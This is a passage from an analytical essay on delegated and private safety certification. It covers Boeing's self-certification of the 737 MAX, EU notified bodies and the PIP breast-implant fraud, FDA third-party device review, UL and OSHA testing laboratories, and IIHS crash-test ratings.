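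This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation made it safer, because pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved over the same decades. A good average can also hide a bad design for a while. The MAX had been carrying passengers for only seventeen months when the first one crashed.

A better defence of delegation is that FAA staff made some of the wrong decisions themselves. They decided what training pilots needed and approved the change to the manual, and they got both wrong because they did not know what MCAS could do. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training. Even if a regulator did every check itself, it would still depend on the company for information.

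The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that MCAS would probably have become safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying it. FAA engineers who knew the details would likely have demanded an issue paper on this new use of the stabiliser. This seems right. Delegation did not create Boeing's commercial pressure, but it removed the outsiders who were most likely to question the reliance on a single sensor and who had no commercial stake in the answer.

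The reviewers also doubted whether complying with every rule is enough to make a complex aircraft safe. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the MAX's certification had followed the regulations. If so, the rules had the same kind of gap as the coffee-pot standard in the first section, and a stricter examiner applying the same rules might also have passed the aircraft.

### The 2020 law and the expert panel

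The FAA brought in an independent board of specialists in aircraft safety and flight testing to review the repaired MCAS (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The new version compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. The MAX returned to American service at the end of 2020.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in the same month. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties for concealing it. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve each new unit member and give members an FAA adviser, and the law prohibits managers from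 interfering with members' work. These measures address the problems in the MCAS case quite closely, but they do less about the conflict of interest, because unit members remain on the company's payroll.

The law also called for an expert panel on companies like Boeing. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and safety procedures that many employees found confusing. Boeing had by then reorganised its unit so that the managers of aircraft programmes no longer supervised the unit's members. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate against members, for instance in pay decisions and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

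### What Boeing got back in 2025 and 2026

The FAA kept Boeing's ODA unit open but took back the final check on finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it found problems with production quality. In May 2025 it renewed the ODA for three years.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations at the 737 factories in 2023 and 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This happened years after the crashes and under the new law. The FAA said it had used its maximum penalty authority, but the sum is a small fraction of the price of one MAX. Ryan (2026) reports in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing paid and that the payment was not disclosed.

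About two weeks after proposing the fines, the FAA began to return the final check to Boeing. From 29 September, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free its inspectors to watch critical assembly work. In July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates for MAX and 787 aircraft again, because the two sets of inspectors had made "comparable production quality findings" over eight months. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said the aim was to be "more collaborative" without softening the requirements.

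Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing was a sensible experiment of a kind regulators rarely run. Both checked the output of the same factories under similar conditions. But Boeing knew it was being evaluated, and the FAA's announcement gives no counts of what either side found. More importantly, the comparison covered how well Boeing builds aircraft, not how well it designs them, and a MAX built flawlessly in 2018 would still have had the dangerous version of MCAS.

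The FAA's own final check also had limits. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA was then issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself, and its inspectors had passed the aircraft, probably because the cabin wall hid the missing bolts. This supports the FAA's argument that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production, if they actually work there.

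After the blowout, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). So Boeing regained the final check while its factories were speeding up, when schedule pressure on unit members is likely to grow.

The FAA has kept more of the work of certifying designs. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas where earlier checks had missed the flaws in MCAS. That approval took almost a decade, which suggests that closer involvement slows certification, although design problems such as an overheating engine anti-ice system also caused delay.

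In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### The airlines' own audit

Airlines have a self-regulatory scheme that involves no delegation. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), their main trade association, started the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Auditors use several hundred standards to assess how an airline manages flying, maintenance, cabin safety and other operations. An airline that corrects its shortfalls goes on a public registry and must normally renew its place every two years. For most of the programme's history, airlines hired IATA-accredited firms to do the audits.

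IATA cannot ground airlines, but IOSA has some force because IATA requires it for membership and because airlines that sell seats on each other's flights use it to check their partners. These partners are second parties with money and reputation at stake, rather like the nuclear industry's mutual insurer.

IATA publishes accident rates for airlines on and off the IOSA registry, a comparison that secrecy prevents in the nuclear industry. It reports that between 2018 and 2022, airlines on the registry had roughly 0.9 accidents per million flights, while other airlines had roughly 2.2. The audit shouldn't get credit for the whole difference, because airlines that join tend to be larger and richer, with newer aircraft, and many come from countries with strong regulators. They would probably have had fewer accidents even without IOSA. The weakest airlines may never apply, or may fail to qualify,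 which would lower the registry's accident rate even if the audit made no airline safer. Tracking the same airlines before and after they joined, or comparing airlines with similar fleets and home regulators, would be a fairer test. Still, even if the registry only identifies safer airlines, it is useful to a partner choosing between them.

An audit of operations also cannot find a fault in the aircraft. Ethiopian Airlines was on the registry when MCAS brought down its flight.

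### Investigators who cannot regulate

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It does not write aviation rules or certify aircraft, and it cannot fine anyone. In the mid-1970s, Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. Under international rules, accident investigations everywhere are meant to prevent future accidents and leave blame to others.

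The NTSB's lack of power helps in some ways. The agency has no earlier approval to defend, and US law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less to lose by cooperating. It also publishes its findings. In its 2025 report on the Alaska Airlines blowout, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision in the factory, and criticised the FAA for failing to act effectively on repeated problems there. If the FAA had run the investigation, it would have had to criticise itself to reach the same conclusion.

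The NTSB depends on both manufacturers and the FAA. Manufacturers take part in its investigations because it needs their engineers, but the board does the analysis and reaches the conclusions itself. The FAA may reject the board's recommendations but must reply formally within 90 days. In September 2019 the NTSB urged the FAA to make manufacturers account for how pilots react to several alarms at once. Boeing had ignored this when it assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Before approving the MAX 7 nearly seven years later, the FAA required changes to the software and crew alerts that drew on both the 2020 law and the board's recommendations.

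## What happens when private certifiers decide which medical devices may be sold?

The FAA delegates much of its checking but issues the type certificate itself. For medical devices, the European Union leaves even the final approval to certifiers, most of them private companies. A certifier must approve a new artificial hip before surgeons can routinely implant it, and the manufacturer chooses the certifier and pays its fees. EU law calls these certifiers notified bodies because a member state designates them and then notifies the European Commission.

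A notified body's certificate has legal force, unlike the heater's certificate in the first section. A company needs one to sell a risky device anywhere in the EU, and a single certificate covers every member state.

### Which devices need a notified body

The system grew out of a 1980s programme to help goods move freely between European countries. Under it, EU laws set general safety requirements and private standards organisations write the technical detail. The authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the law, and the manufacturer marks it "CE". Verbruggen and van Leeuwen argue in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that free trade was the main aim of the device rules and patient protection was secondary.

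The current law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). It sorts devices into four risk classes, according to *EU MDR 2017/745 Explained*, a guide from the certification company DQS.

| Class | Examples | What the notified body does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchairs, walking sticks | Usually nothing; the manufacturer declares that the device complies |
| IIa | Hearing aids | Audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews a sample of its technical files |
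| IIb | Ventilators, infusion pumps | The same, with a larger sample; for most implants, every file |
| III | Hip replacements, breast implants, pacemakers | Audits the quality system and reviews the file for every device |

Article 35, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Notified Bodies*, requires a country with notified bodies to appoint an authority to assess, designate and monitor them, along with their subcontractors and subsidiaries. This authority does roughly what an accreditation body does in other industries, but it can also stop a certifier from certifying medical devices.

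### An artificial hip on its way to market

Suppose a small company has designed a new artificial hip. It looks for a notified body whose designation covers joint implants, compares quotes and signs a contract. The notified body must publish a list of its standard fees. The company may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same device, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. This disclosure rule closes the gap that confidentiality left in the heater example.

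The company then hands over a technical file on the design, materials, risks, laboratory tests and clinical evidence. The notified body's specialists review the file, and its auditors visit the factory. At this stage they generally rely on reports from private laboratories rather than testing the hip themselves. The company pays both the laboratories and the notified body.

For a new implant in class III, the notified body normally also sends its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of medical experts appointed by the Commission. The panel can give an opinion but has no veto. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years and then audits the company at least once a year. National authorities don't have to approve a hip implant before it is sold, but they can order it off the market later if it is unsafe.

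### What PIP hid

The worst known failure of this system happened under the law that came before the 2017 regulation. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded by Jean-Claude Mas, made and sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. The dates and most of the facts below come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

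TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After breast implants moved up to class III, PIP submitted its design on 25 February 2004, and TÜV certified it less than three weeks later. The design specified a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil.

By then many of the implants contained a much cheaper gel of PIP's own, made from industrial silicone, which it had been using since October 2002. PIP deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, and its employees hid the evidence in the factory whenever they heard that an audit was coming. But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil purchases. Anyone who read these could see a steep drop from 2002 and no purchases in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants.

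In 2009 the French device regulator received information about possible problems with PIP's breast implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The regulator's inspectors visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that the gel did not match the file. PIP was in liquidation two weeks later. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reports that about 300,000 women had the implants.

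A woman with PIP implants could not find out which gel she had without surgery, because PIP used the two gels at random. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. Mas received a four-year prison sentence for fraud, according to AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018).

### What TÜV looked at

TÜV assessed the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, it announced every assessment in advance and never physically examined an implant. Its auditors visited the purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and they told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. Yet they either did not notice that PIP had stopped buying the approved gel or did not ask why.

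TÜV said the fraud was "undetectable". Its lawyers argued before the Cour de cassation that comparing PIP's gel purchases with its production was complicated accounting, because PIP bought many materials for many products and might have been using up old stock. They also argued that the rules required only periodic audits and spot checks unless there were signs of trouble. They said there were no such signs, because PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' did from 2002 to 2007, and that under the rules incident reports did not go to notified bodies anyway.

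Old stock could reasonably explain a year of low gel purchases, but it is a poor explanation for a factory making 20,000 implants without buying any approved gel. The French judges pointed out that one call to NuSil would have confirmed the problem.

### Who pays when the certifier misses a fraud?

PIP was bankrupt, so thousands of women sued TÜV instead, and the courts disagreed for a decade.

In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000 over PIP implants she had received in 2008 and later had removed. A district court dismissed her claim in 2013, partly because she could not prove that her implants contained the industrial gel. An appeal court held that TÜV owed patients no duty, since the purpose of certification was to let the manufacturer sell its product. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body.

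The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*, held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies do their work to protect patients. It left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law.

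Four months later the German court ruled against Schmitt. It could not conclude from the facts she had presented that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

French courts, by contrast, eventually ruled against TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the ruling in 2015. The Cour de cassation quashed that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. The Aix court changed its position in a second, larger case. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld a provisional payment of €3,000 to each. It rejected claims from 6,205 others whose documents did not show they had the model TÜV certified.

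In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV and its French sister company had been at fault. It accepted that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud. It sent the question of damages to another court because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. The same court issued further rulings on the certifier's liability in 2024 (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

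Courts in both countries applied the same EU rule to the same audits. They probably reached different results because the French judges could draw on a criminal investigation, including the auditors' own statements. A patient in an ordinary lawsuit rarely has such evidence.

Under *Schmitt*, a notified body must act on evidence of wrongdoing but has no general duty to look for it. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, who wrote before the later French rulings, see this as a deeper problem with the judgment, because announced visits are very unlikely to uncover such evidence. They add that certification was never designed to catch fraud and depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules. A certifier that asks fewer questions may be less likely to be held liable, although the French rulings reduce that advantage, since TÜV lost over figures that its auditors had in front of them.

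Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be careful, but it works far more slowly than the nuclear industry's mutual insurer. The French courts only settled whether TÜV was at fault thirteen years after PIP closed.

### A hip that did not exist

PIP deceived its certifier, but a certifier may also accept a dangerous device when the danger is disclosed. In 2012 journalists from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company and a metal-on-metal artificial hip, based on a real hip that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010 because it failed too often. Their file disclosed that the hip could release metal into the patient's body. They offered the hip to several notified bodies, and one in the Czech Republic reviewed the file and indicated that it was willing to approve it.

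The test had limits. No notified body issued a certificate, and a factory audit would presumably have revealed that the factory did not exist. The journalists approached only some of the roughly 80 notified bodies then operating, so the test did not measure how common lax reviews were. But a manufacturer with an unsafe hip implant needed only one willing certifier, anywhere in the EU, to sell it throughout the EU.

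### Stricter rules and a long queue

In 2013, before the new law was passed, the Commission arranged for experts from other countries to join national authorities when they assessed notified bodies, and it recommended unannounced audits. The 2017 regulation made both compulsory. In the final text, the Council of the European Union (2017) called for the supervision of notified bodies to be "significantly reinforced".

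Several of the new rules correspond closely to the failures in the PIP case. A notified body must visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For class III devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made. An authority must review some of a notified body's assessments itself, and authorities from different countries review one another. Every existing notified body had to apply again for designation under the stricter criteria.

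Many notified bodies, the private organizations that certify medical devices in the EU, stopped certifying devices or merged with others, and the British ones lost their status because of Brexit. When the EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies were designated under it, though the number had risen to about 50 by 2025. Those that remained had more work to do on each file and had to re-examine devices that had been on sale for years.

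By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. More than 20,000 old certificates would soon expire, and getting a new one commonly took 13 to 18 months. Manufacturers had an obvious interest in warning that they would withdraw products, but heart specialists also reported trouble getting children's devices, which sell in small numbers.

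The EU responded by postponing its own rules. Eurlexa, a legal database, lists a 2020 amendment that changed the starting dates and a 2023 one that changed how often authorities fully re-assess notified bodies. The largest extension, in March 2023, gave most manufacturers of the riskiest devices until the end of 2027, and others until the end of 2028, if they had applied for a new certificate in time and did not significantly change the device. More than seventeen years after the PIP scandal broke, hospitals will therefore still be able to buy some implants approved under the law that failed to stop it.

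In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would, among other changes, replace the fixed five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews that depend on the device's risk. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

The queue does not prove that the stricter rules were wrong. A country could have designated a lax certifier quickly under the old system, and the fall in numbers partly reflects the removal of bodies that should not have been approving implants. The mistake was mostly in the timing. The EU tightened the requirements for certifiers and for devices at the same moment, and it takes years to train specialists who can judge a heart valve. A shortage does have one odd benefit, in that a certifier with a long waiting list has less reason to fear losing a customer. (A later section looks at deliberate ways to reduce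 that fear.)

### In the United States, the FDA decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews high-risk devices itself. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer files a "510(k)" submission, named after a section of the law, to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA decides on these too. Manufacturers pay fees to the FDA, but they can't switch to another regulator if they dislike the decision.

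In 2000, the FDA refused to let PIP sell its silicone implants in the United States. But government review can also fail. Before the journalists copied the recalled hip, the FDA had cleared a version of it because that version seemed equivalent enough to older hips.

Outside reviewers play a small part in this system. A voluntary pilot began in 1996, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2025), and Congress made it a programme the following year. A manufacturer with an eligible low- or moderate-risk device can hire an FDA-accredited organisation to do the main review. The organisation sends the FDA the file and a recommendation, and the FDA should decide within 30 days.

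Few manufacturers use the programme. It accepted 67 submissions in the year to September 2025, and two companies handled 65 of them, according to the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026). The FDA received 4,151 submissions of this type that year, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*, so outsiders reviewed about 1.6 per cent. That share had peaked at 9.3 per cent in 2008 and fallen to 2.4 per cent by 2020, according to figures that Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* takes from an article by physicians at Johns Hopkins University. The physicians suspected that weak reviews too often led the FDA to repeat the work.

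In a 2018 plan, the FDA admitted that it had routinely repeated the outside reviews for many types of device, which defeated the purpose of having them. Part of the problem was that outside reviewers lacked the confidential databases, templates and experienced mentors that the FDA's own reviewers had. The plan limited the programme to simpler devices and promised better training. It also introduced a sensible way to build trust, in which the FDA would repeat all of a new reviewer's early work, check progressively less as long as the results held up, and go back to repeating everything if they did not.

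The target for September 2021 was that at least 85 per cent of outside reviews would need no substantive repeat. The quarterly reports don't give that percentage, but they show that the FDA sent 19 requests for more information on 61 completed submissions in the year to September 2025. For submissions from the year before, the whole process took an average of 149 days with an outside reviewer, compared with the FDA's average of 139 days for all 510(k) submissions. So manufacturers who paid an outside reviewer did not save time on average, even though their devices were meant to be simpler.

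The reports also show that the outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 submissions from October 2022 onwards that were finished by March 2026. The FDA cleared 203 of them and refused nine, and the rest ended without a decision, mostly because they were withdrawn. Applicants pay the reviewers, so a perfect approval record looks bad. Much of it could have an innocent explanation, since manufacturers can correct faults during the review and hopeless applications may never reach the FDA. But the nine refusals show that the reviewers sometimes recommended devices that the FDA would not clear.

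### Fabricated laboratory data

The FDA itself decides which devices may be sold, but it does not test most of them. Like a notified body, it relies on data from laboratories that manufacturers hire. In February 2024 it warned the industry that a growing number of these laboratories, including some in China and India, were fabricating data or copying results from tests of other devices, according to RAPS's *FDA warns industry about potential data integrity*.

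That September the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and one at Soochow University in Suzhou, over poor oversight and violations of animal care rules. In February 2025 the agency reported identical results in different studies of whether device materials are toxic to living cells (Lenz, 2025, *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*). By May it was rejecting all study data from both laboratories until they addressed the problems.

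A manufacturer that saw only its own report, or a notified body that saw only its own clients' files, would have had trouble spotting a copied result. The FDA can compare the reports it receives from competing manufacturers all over the world. This is an advantage of having one central reviewer, even one that runs few tests itself.

Alston & Bird's *Addressing Data Integrity Challenges in Medical Device Submissions* (2025) points out that the rejection affected every applicant that had relied on Mid-Link's data, including any that had chosen the laboratory in good faith. The FDA now encourages manufacturers to use laboratories accredited under a scheme it runs, and has told them to check carefully any test they did not perform themselves.

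## What do laboratories and non-profit testers achieve for household products and cars?

The FDA can reject a laboratory's data because it decides which medical devices reach patients, but no American agency approves a toaster before it goes on sale. For most household electrical goods, the only outside check before sale comes from a private laboratory, and federal law generally doesn't require it. Cars must meet legal safety standards, but some of the crash tests that have changed them most come from a non-profit body that has no power to stop a car from being sold.

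### How one laboratory's mark came to matter

Fire insurers backed the best-known American testing laboratory because they feared electricity. Builders ran miles of wiring through plaster and jute halls for the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and insurers considered refusing to cover the site. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect it. Merrill had already proposed a testing laboratory to his employer, an insurers' association in Boston, which turned him down. After the fair, insurers and some equipment manufacturers supported the idea, and in 1894 he opened what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) above a fire patrol station. According to UL's authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), his first report found that an asbestos paper was fireproof but no good as an electrical insulator.

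By 1916 a UL test took about a month on average. The manufacturer sent samples and paid whether or not they passed. About half passed, and UL sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. UL would not consult for the makers of products that failed, and the ISO/IEC standard for certifiers now imposes a similar rule. From 1906 UL also issued labels for individual products and inspected the factories that used them. It issued fifty million labels a year in 1915 and fifty million a month in 1923.

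In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association that had subsidised it, and came to depend on manufacturers' fees. Merrill wanted this independence because some outsiders thought UL served the insurers' agenda. But insurers wanted strict tests because they lost money when a bad product burned down a house, while the manufacturers who now funded UL mainly wanted to pass and get the label. Insurers still had influence, which probably helped to keep UL strict. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent underwriters, had to approve UL's findings, and a label that insurers no longer trusted would have been worth little to manufacturers.

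Building codes also made the mark more important. In 1914 UL, the insurers' board and the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the National Electrical Code, agreed that UL alone would judge whether devices were technically suitable. States and cities adopt the code as law, and their inspectors commonly accept equipment because a trusted laboratory has listed it. Some cities and states rely on the federal government's list of such laboratories, as Boise does in its guidance on electrical testing. Large retailers often require a mark too, as in the heater example.

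It is hard to tell how much safer this made people's homes. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) credits itself with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths", but wiring methods, fire services and building design all improved over the same decades. UL and its allies also helped to make asbestos, which resists fire very well, popular in houses and schools. Their tests were about fire, so they could not reveal what the fibres did to people's lungs.

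### Laboratories that compete under a regulator's eye

At first, the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, named or implied only two acceptable certifiers, UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory with its own roots in insurance. Other laboratories complained that they were losing business as a result, according to OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (1999). In 1988 OSHA opened the work to any organisation that could qualify as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, and UL and Factory Mutual became two of several recognised laboratories.

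An applicant names the test standards it wants to use and the sites where it will work. OSHA staff review the application and usually visit, typically for two or three days under the 1999 procedures. The agency then publishes a preliminary finding, takes public comments for at least 30 days, and decides. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the approved standards and sites. The rule, eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the makers and sellers of the products it tests and of the employers who use them. The laboratory must also inspect factories while they are making the certified products.

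Manufacturers ask one or more laboratories for a price and a timetable. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* explains that the agency considers every laboratory recognised for a given standard capable of certifying to it, and does not rank them. Laboratories therefore have little to gain from being known as the strictest, and compete mainly on price, speed and service. European notified bodies face the same commercial pressure. The American programme limits it better in one respect, because a single agency audits every laboratory and none can look for a more lenient supervisor in another country. The laboratories pay OSHA the full cost of these audits in advance, and OSHA begins to revoke the recognition of any laboratory that doesn't pay.

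OSHA also used that power in 2008, when it ended the recognition of Applied Research Laboratories after finding deficiencies in its testing and certification, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008). But the programme covers only 39 types of product, mostly electrical, and OSHA has authority only over employers. If an inspector finds an uncertified machine in a workshop, OSHA can penalise the workshop's owner but not the company that made the machine. A familiar logo also may not show that a product is certified under the programme. OSHA warns that laboratories sometimes put the same or similar marks on products they have certified for other purposes.

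Private organisations, not OSHA, write the test standards, and their procedures must consider the views of manufacturers, users, experts and public authorities. This saves the agency a great deal of technical work but makes it dependent on those organisations. Gaulin reports in *OSHA Deletes 16 Recognized Test Standards from the NRTL Program* that when standards organisations withdrew 16 of the standards in the programme, OSHA deleted them from its list.

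UL writes many of the standards that its competitors use. It has divided into three organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The institutes do research, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Solutions, a commercial company, tests and certifies products. The first two are non-profit. The separation is incomplete, because the standards organisation kept control of UL Solutions when the company sold shares to the public in 2024. The body that writes standards for competing laboratories therefore profits when UL Solutions wins a customer. Outside experts vote on those standards, which limits the scope for favouritism.

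Brundage and colleagues cite consumer-product laboratories as evidence that companies will share sensitive information with an examiner under controlled terms. Companies do share it, but one tradeoff is that the public seldom hears about the products that fail.

### A tester that insurers pay for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) publishes the results of cars that fail its tests. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959 to support others' road-safety work, and ten years later it became a research organisation under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief (IIHS's *Who we are*). More than 100 insurers now support it, and they write 94 per cent of American private car liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*. No large insurer therefore benefits from safer cars without sharing the cost of the institute's work.

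Insurers pay when people get hurt, so their interest in preventing injuries mostly matches the public's. They also pay for dented bumpers, and IIHS rates systems that prevent low-speed reversing crashes, which rarely injure anyone badly but are among the most common insurance claims. IIHS (2025) says it does these tests only as time permits, because its main mission is to save lives.

IIHS's *About our tests* says that IIHS buys the cars for crash tests at its own facility from dealers, as an ordinary customer would. This removes a weakness of the heater's certificate in the first section, for which the company chose the samples that the laboratory tested. A manufacturer that wants a test outside the regular schedule reimburses IIHS for the car.

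IIHS chooses new tests by looking for deaths that existing tests have not prevented. When it began to rate cars in 1995, the government was already crashing them head-on across their full width, which mainly challenges seat belts and airbags. IIHS instead crashed each car so that only 40 per cent of its width hit a barrier, which is harder on the structure. About half the cars did badly at first, but manufacturers improved them until nearly every new model got the top rating. People still died in these cars, and IIHS researchers found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured the driver involved only the front corner, as when a car clips a tree or an oncoming vehicle.

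The small-overlap test of 2012 copies that kind of crash. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with 25 per cent of its width, on the driver's side. The barrier often misses the long rails that absorb energy in other frontal crashes, so the force goes into the wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet. Engineers measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin, read the sensors in a dummy, and judge how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They then rate the car as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

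In the first results, two of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars were rated good and one acceptable. The Mercedes C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated poor (Claims Journal (2012)).

### What publication changed

IIHS could not order these manufacturers to do anything. But buyers look at the ratings, manufacturers advertise the awards that go with them, and a car must do well in the tests to win one. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

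But the same study found that some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. Engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side, and only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4's cabin caved in by up to 13 inches more than it had on the driver's side, and the car would have rated poor. In some cars, even an engineer could not see the difference between the two sides from outside.

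Manufacturers had not committed fraud, since IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, and drivers were better protected. The passenger's side seems to have lagged because nobody else ran the small-overlap test. When IIHS repeated its older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, both did well, and its engineers noted that countries where people drive on the left already tested that side. IIHS added a passenger-side small-overlap rating in 2017.

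In the first small-overlap tests, about 10 per cent of vehicles were rated good and 40 per cent poor. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by 2023 virtually every vehicle was rated good on both sides. However, a popular model can go years without an adequate fix. The four-door Jeep Wrangler tipped onto its side in a test of the 2019 model and again in 2022, after a first round of changes. IIHS's *Jeep Wrangler modifications solve crash-test tipping issue* (2026) reports that only vehicles built after October 2025 have a frame that keeps them upright. A regulator with the power to recall the Wrangler might have secured a fix sooner, but the law did not require the car to pass this test.

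Government rules sometimes catch up with IIHS's standards. In 2010, the government adopted head-restraint standards that matched IIHS's requirements for height and distance from the head, and it later phased in a roof-strength rule similar to the IIHS standard for a good rating. IIHS retires tests that nearly all vehicles pass and introduces harder ones.

### Do better ratings save lives?

In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, IIHS's researchers compared driver deaths with police-reported frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 to see whether better test ratings meant fewer deaths on the road. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars with good small-overlap ratings were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for cars rated acceptable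 and 5 per cent for those rated marginal, though the 5 per cent reduction was not statistically significant.

The redesigns probably reduce driver deaths by more than 12 per cent in the small-overlap crashes they were meant for. The 12 per cent figure covers all frontal crashes, because federal records do not identify small-overlap ones. If small-overlap crashes account for roughly a quarter of driver deaths in frontal crashes, and if all the benefit falls there, the redesigns prevent about half of those deaths. That is a rough upper estimate, because a stronger cabin should help in other crashes as well.

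The result is also open to doubt because IIHS was evaluating its own work, and because cars with good ratings tended to be later designs, which may have been safer in ways the study did not adjust for. The difference between good and acceptable is so small that a good rating, which the safety awards require, may add little safety over an acceptable one.

The evidence for an older test is stronger. Among vehicles with side airbags, drivers of those rated good in the side test were 70 per cent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of those rated poor (IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011)). The researchers could isolate the kind of crash the test simulates. People who buy good-rated cars may differ from those who buy poor-rated ones, but this is still better evidence than we have for the nuclear industry's private grades or the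 UL mark. It exists because both the ratings and the data on deaths are public.

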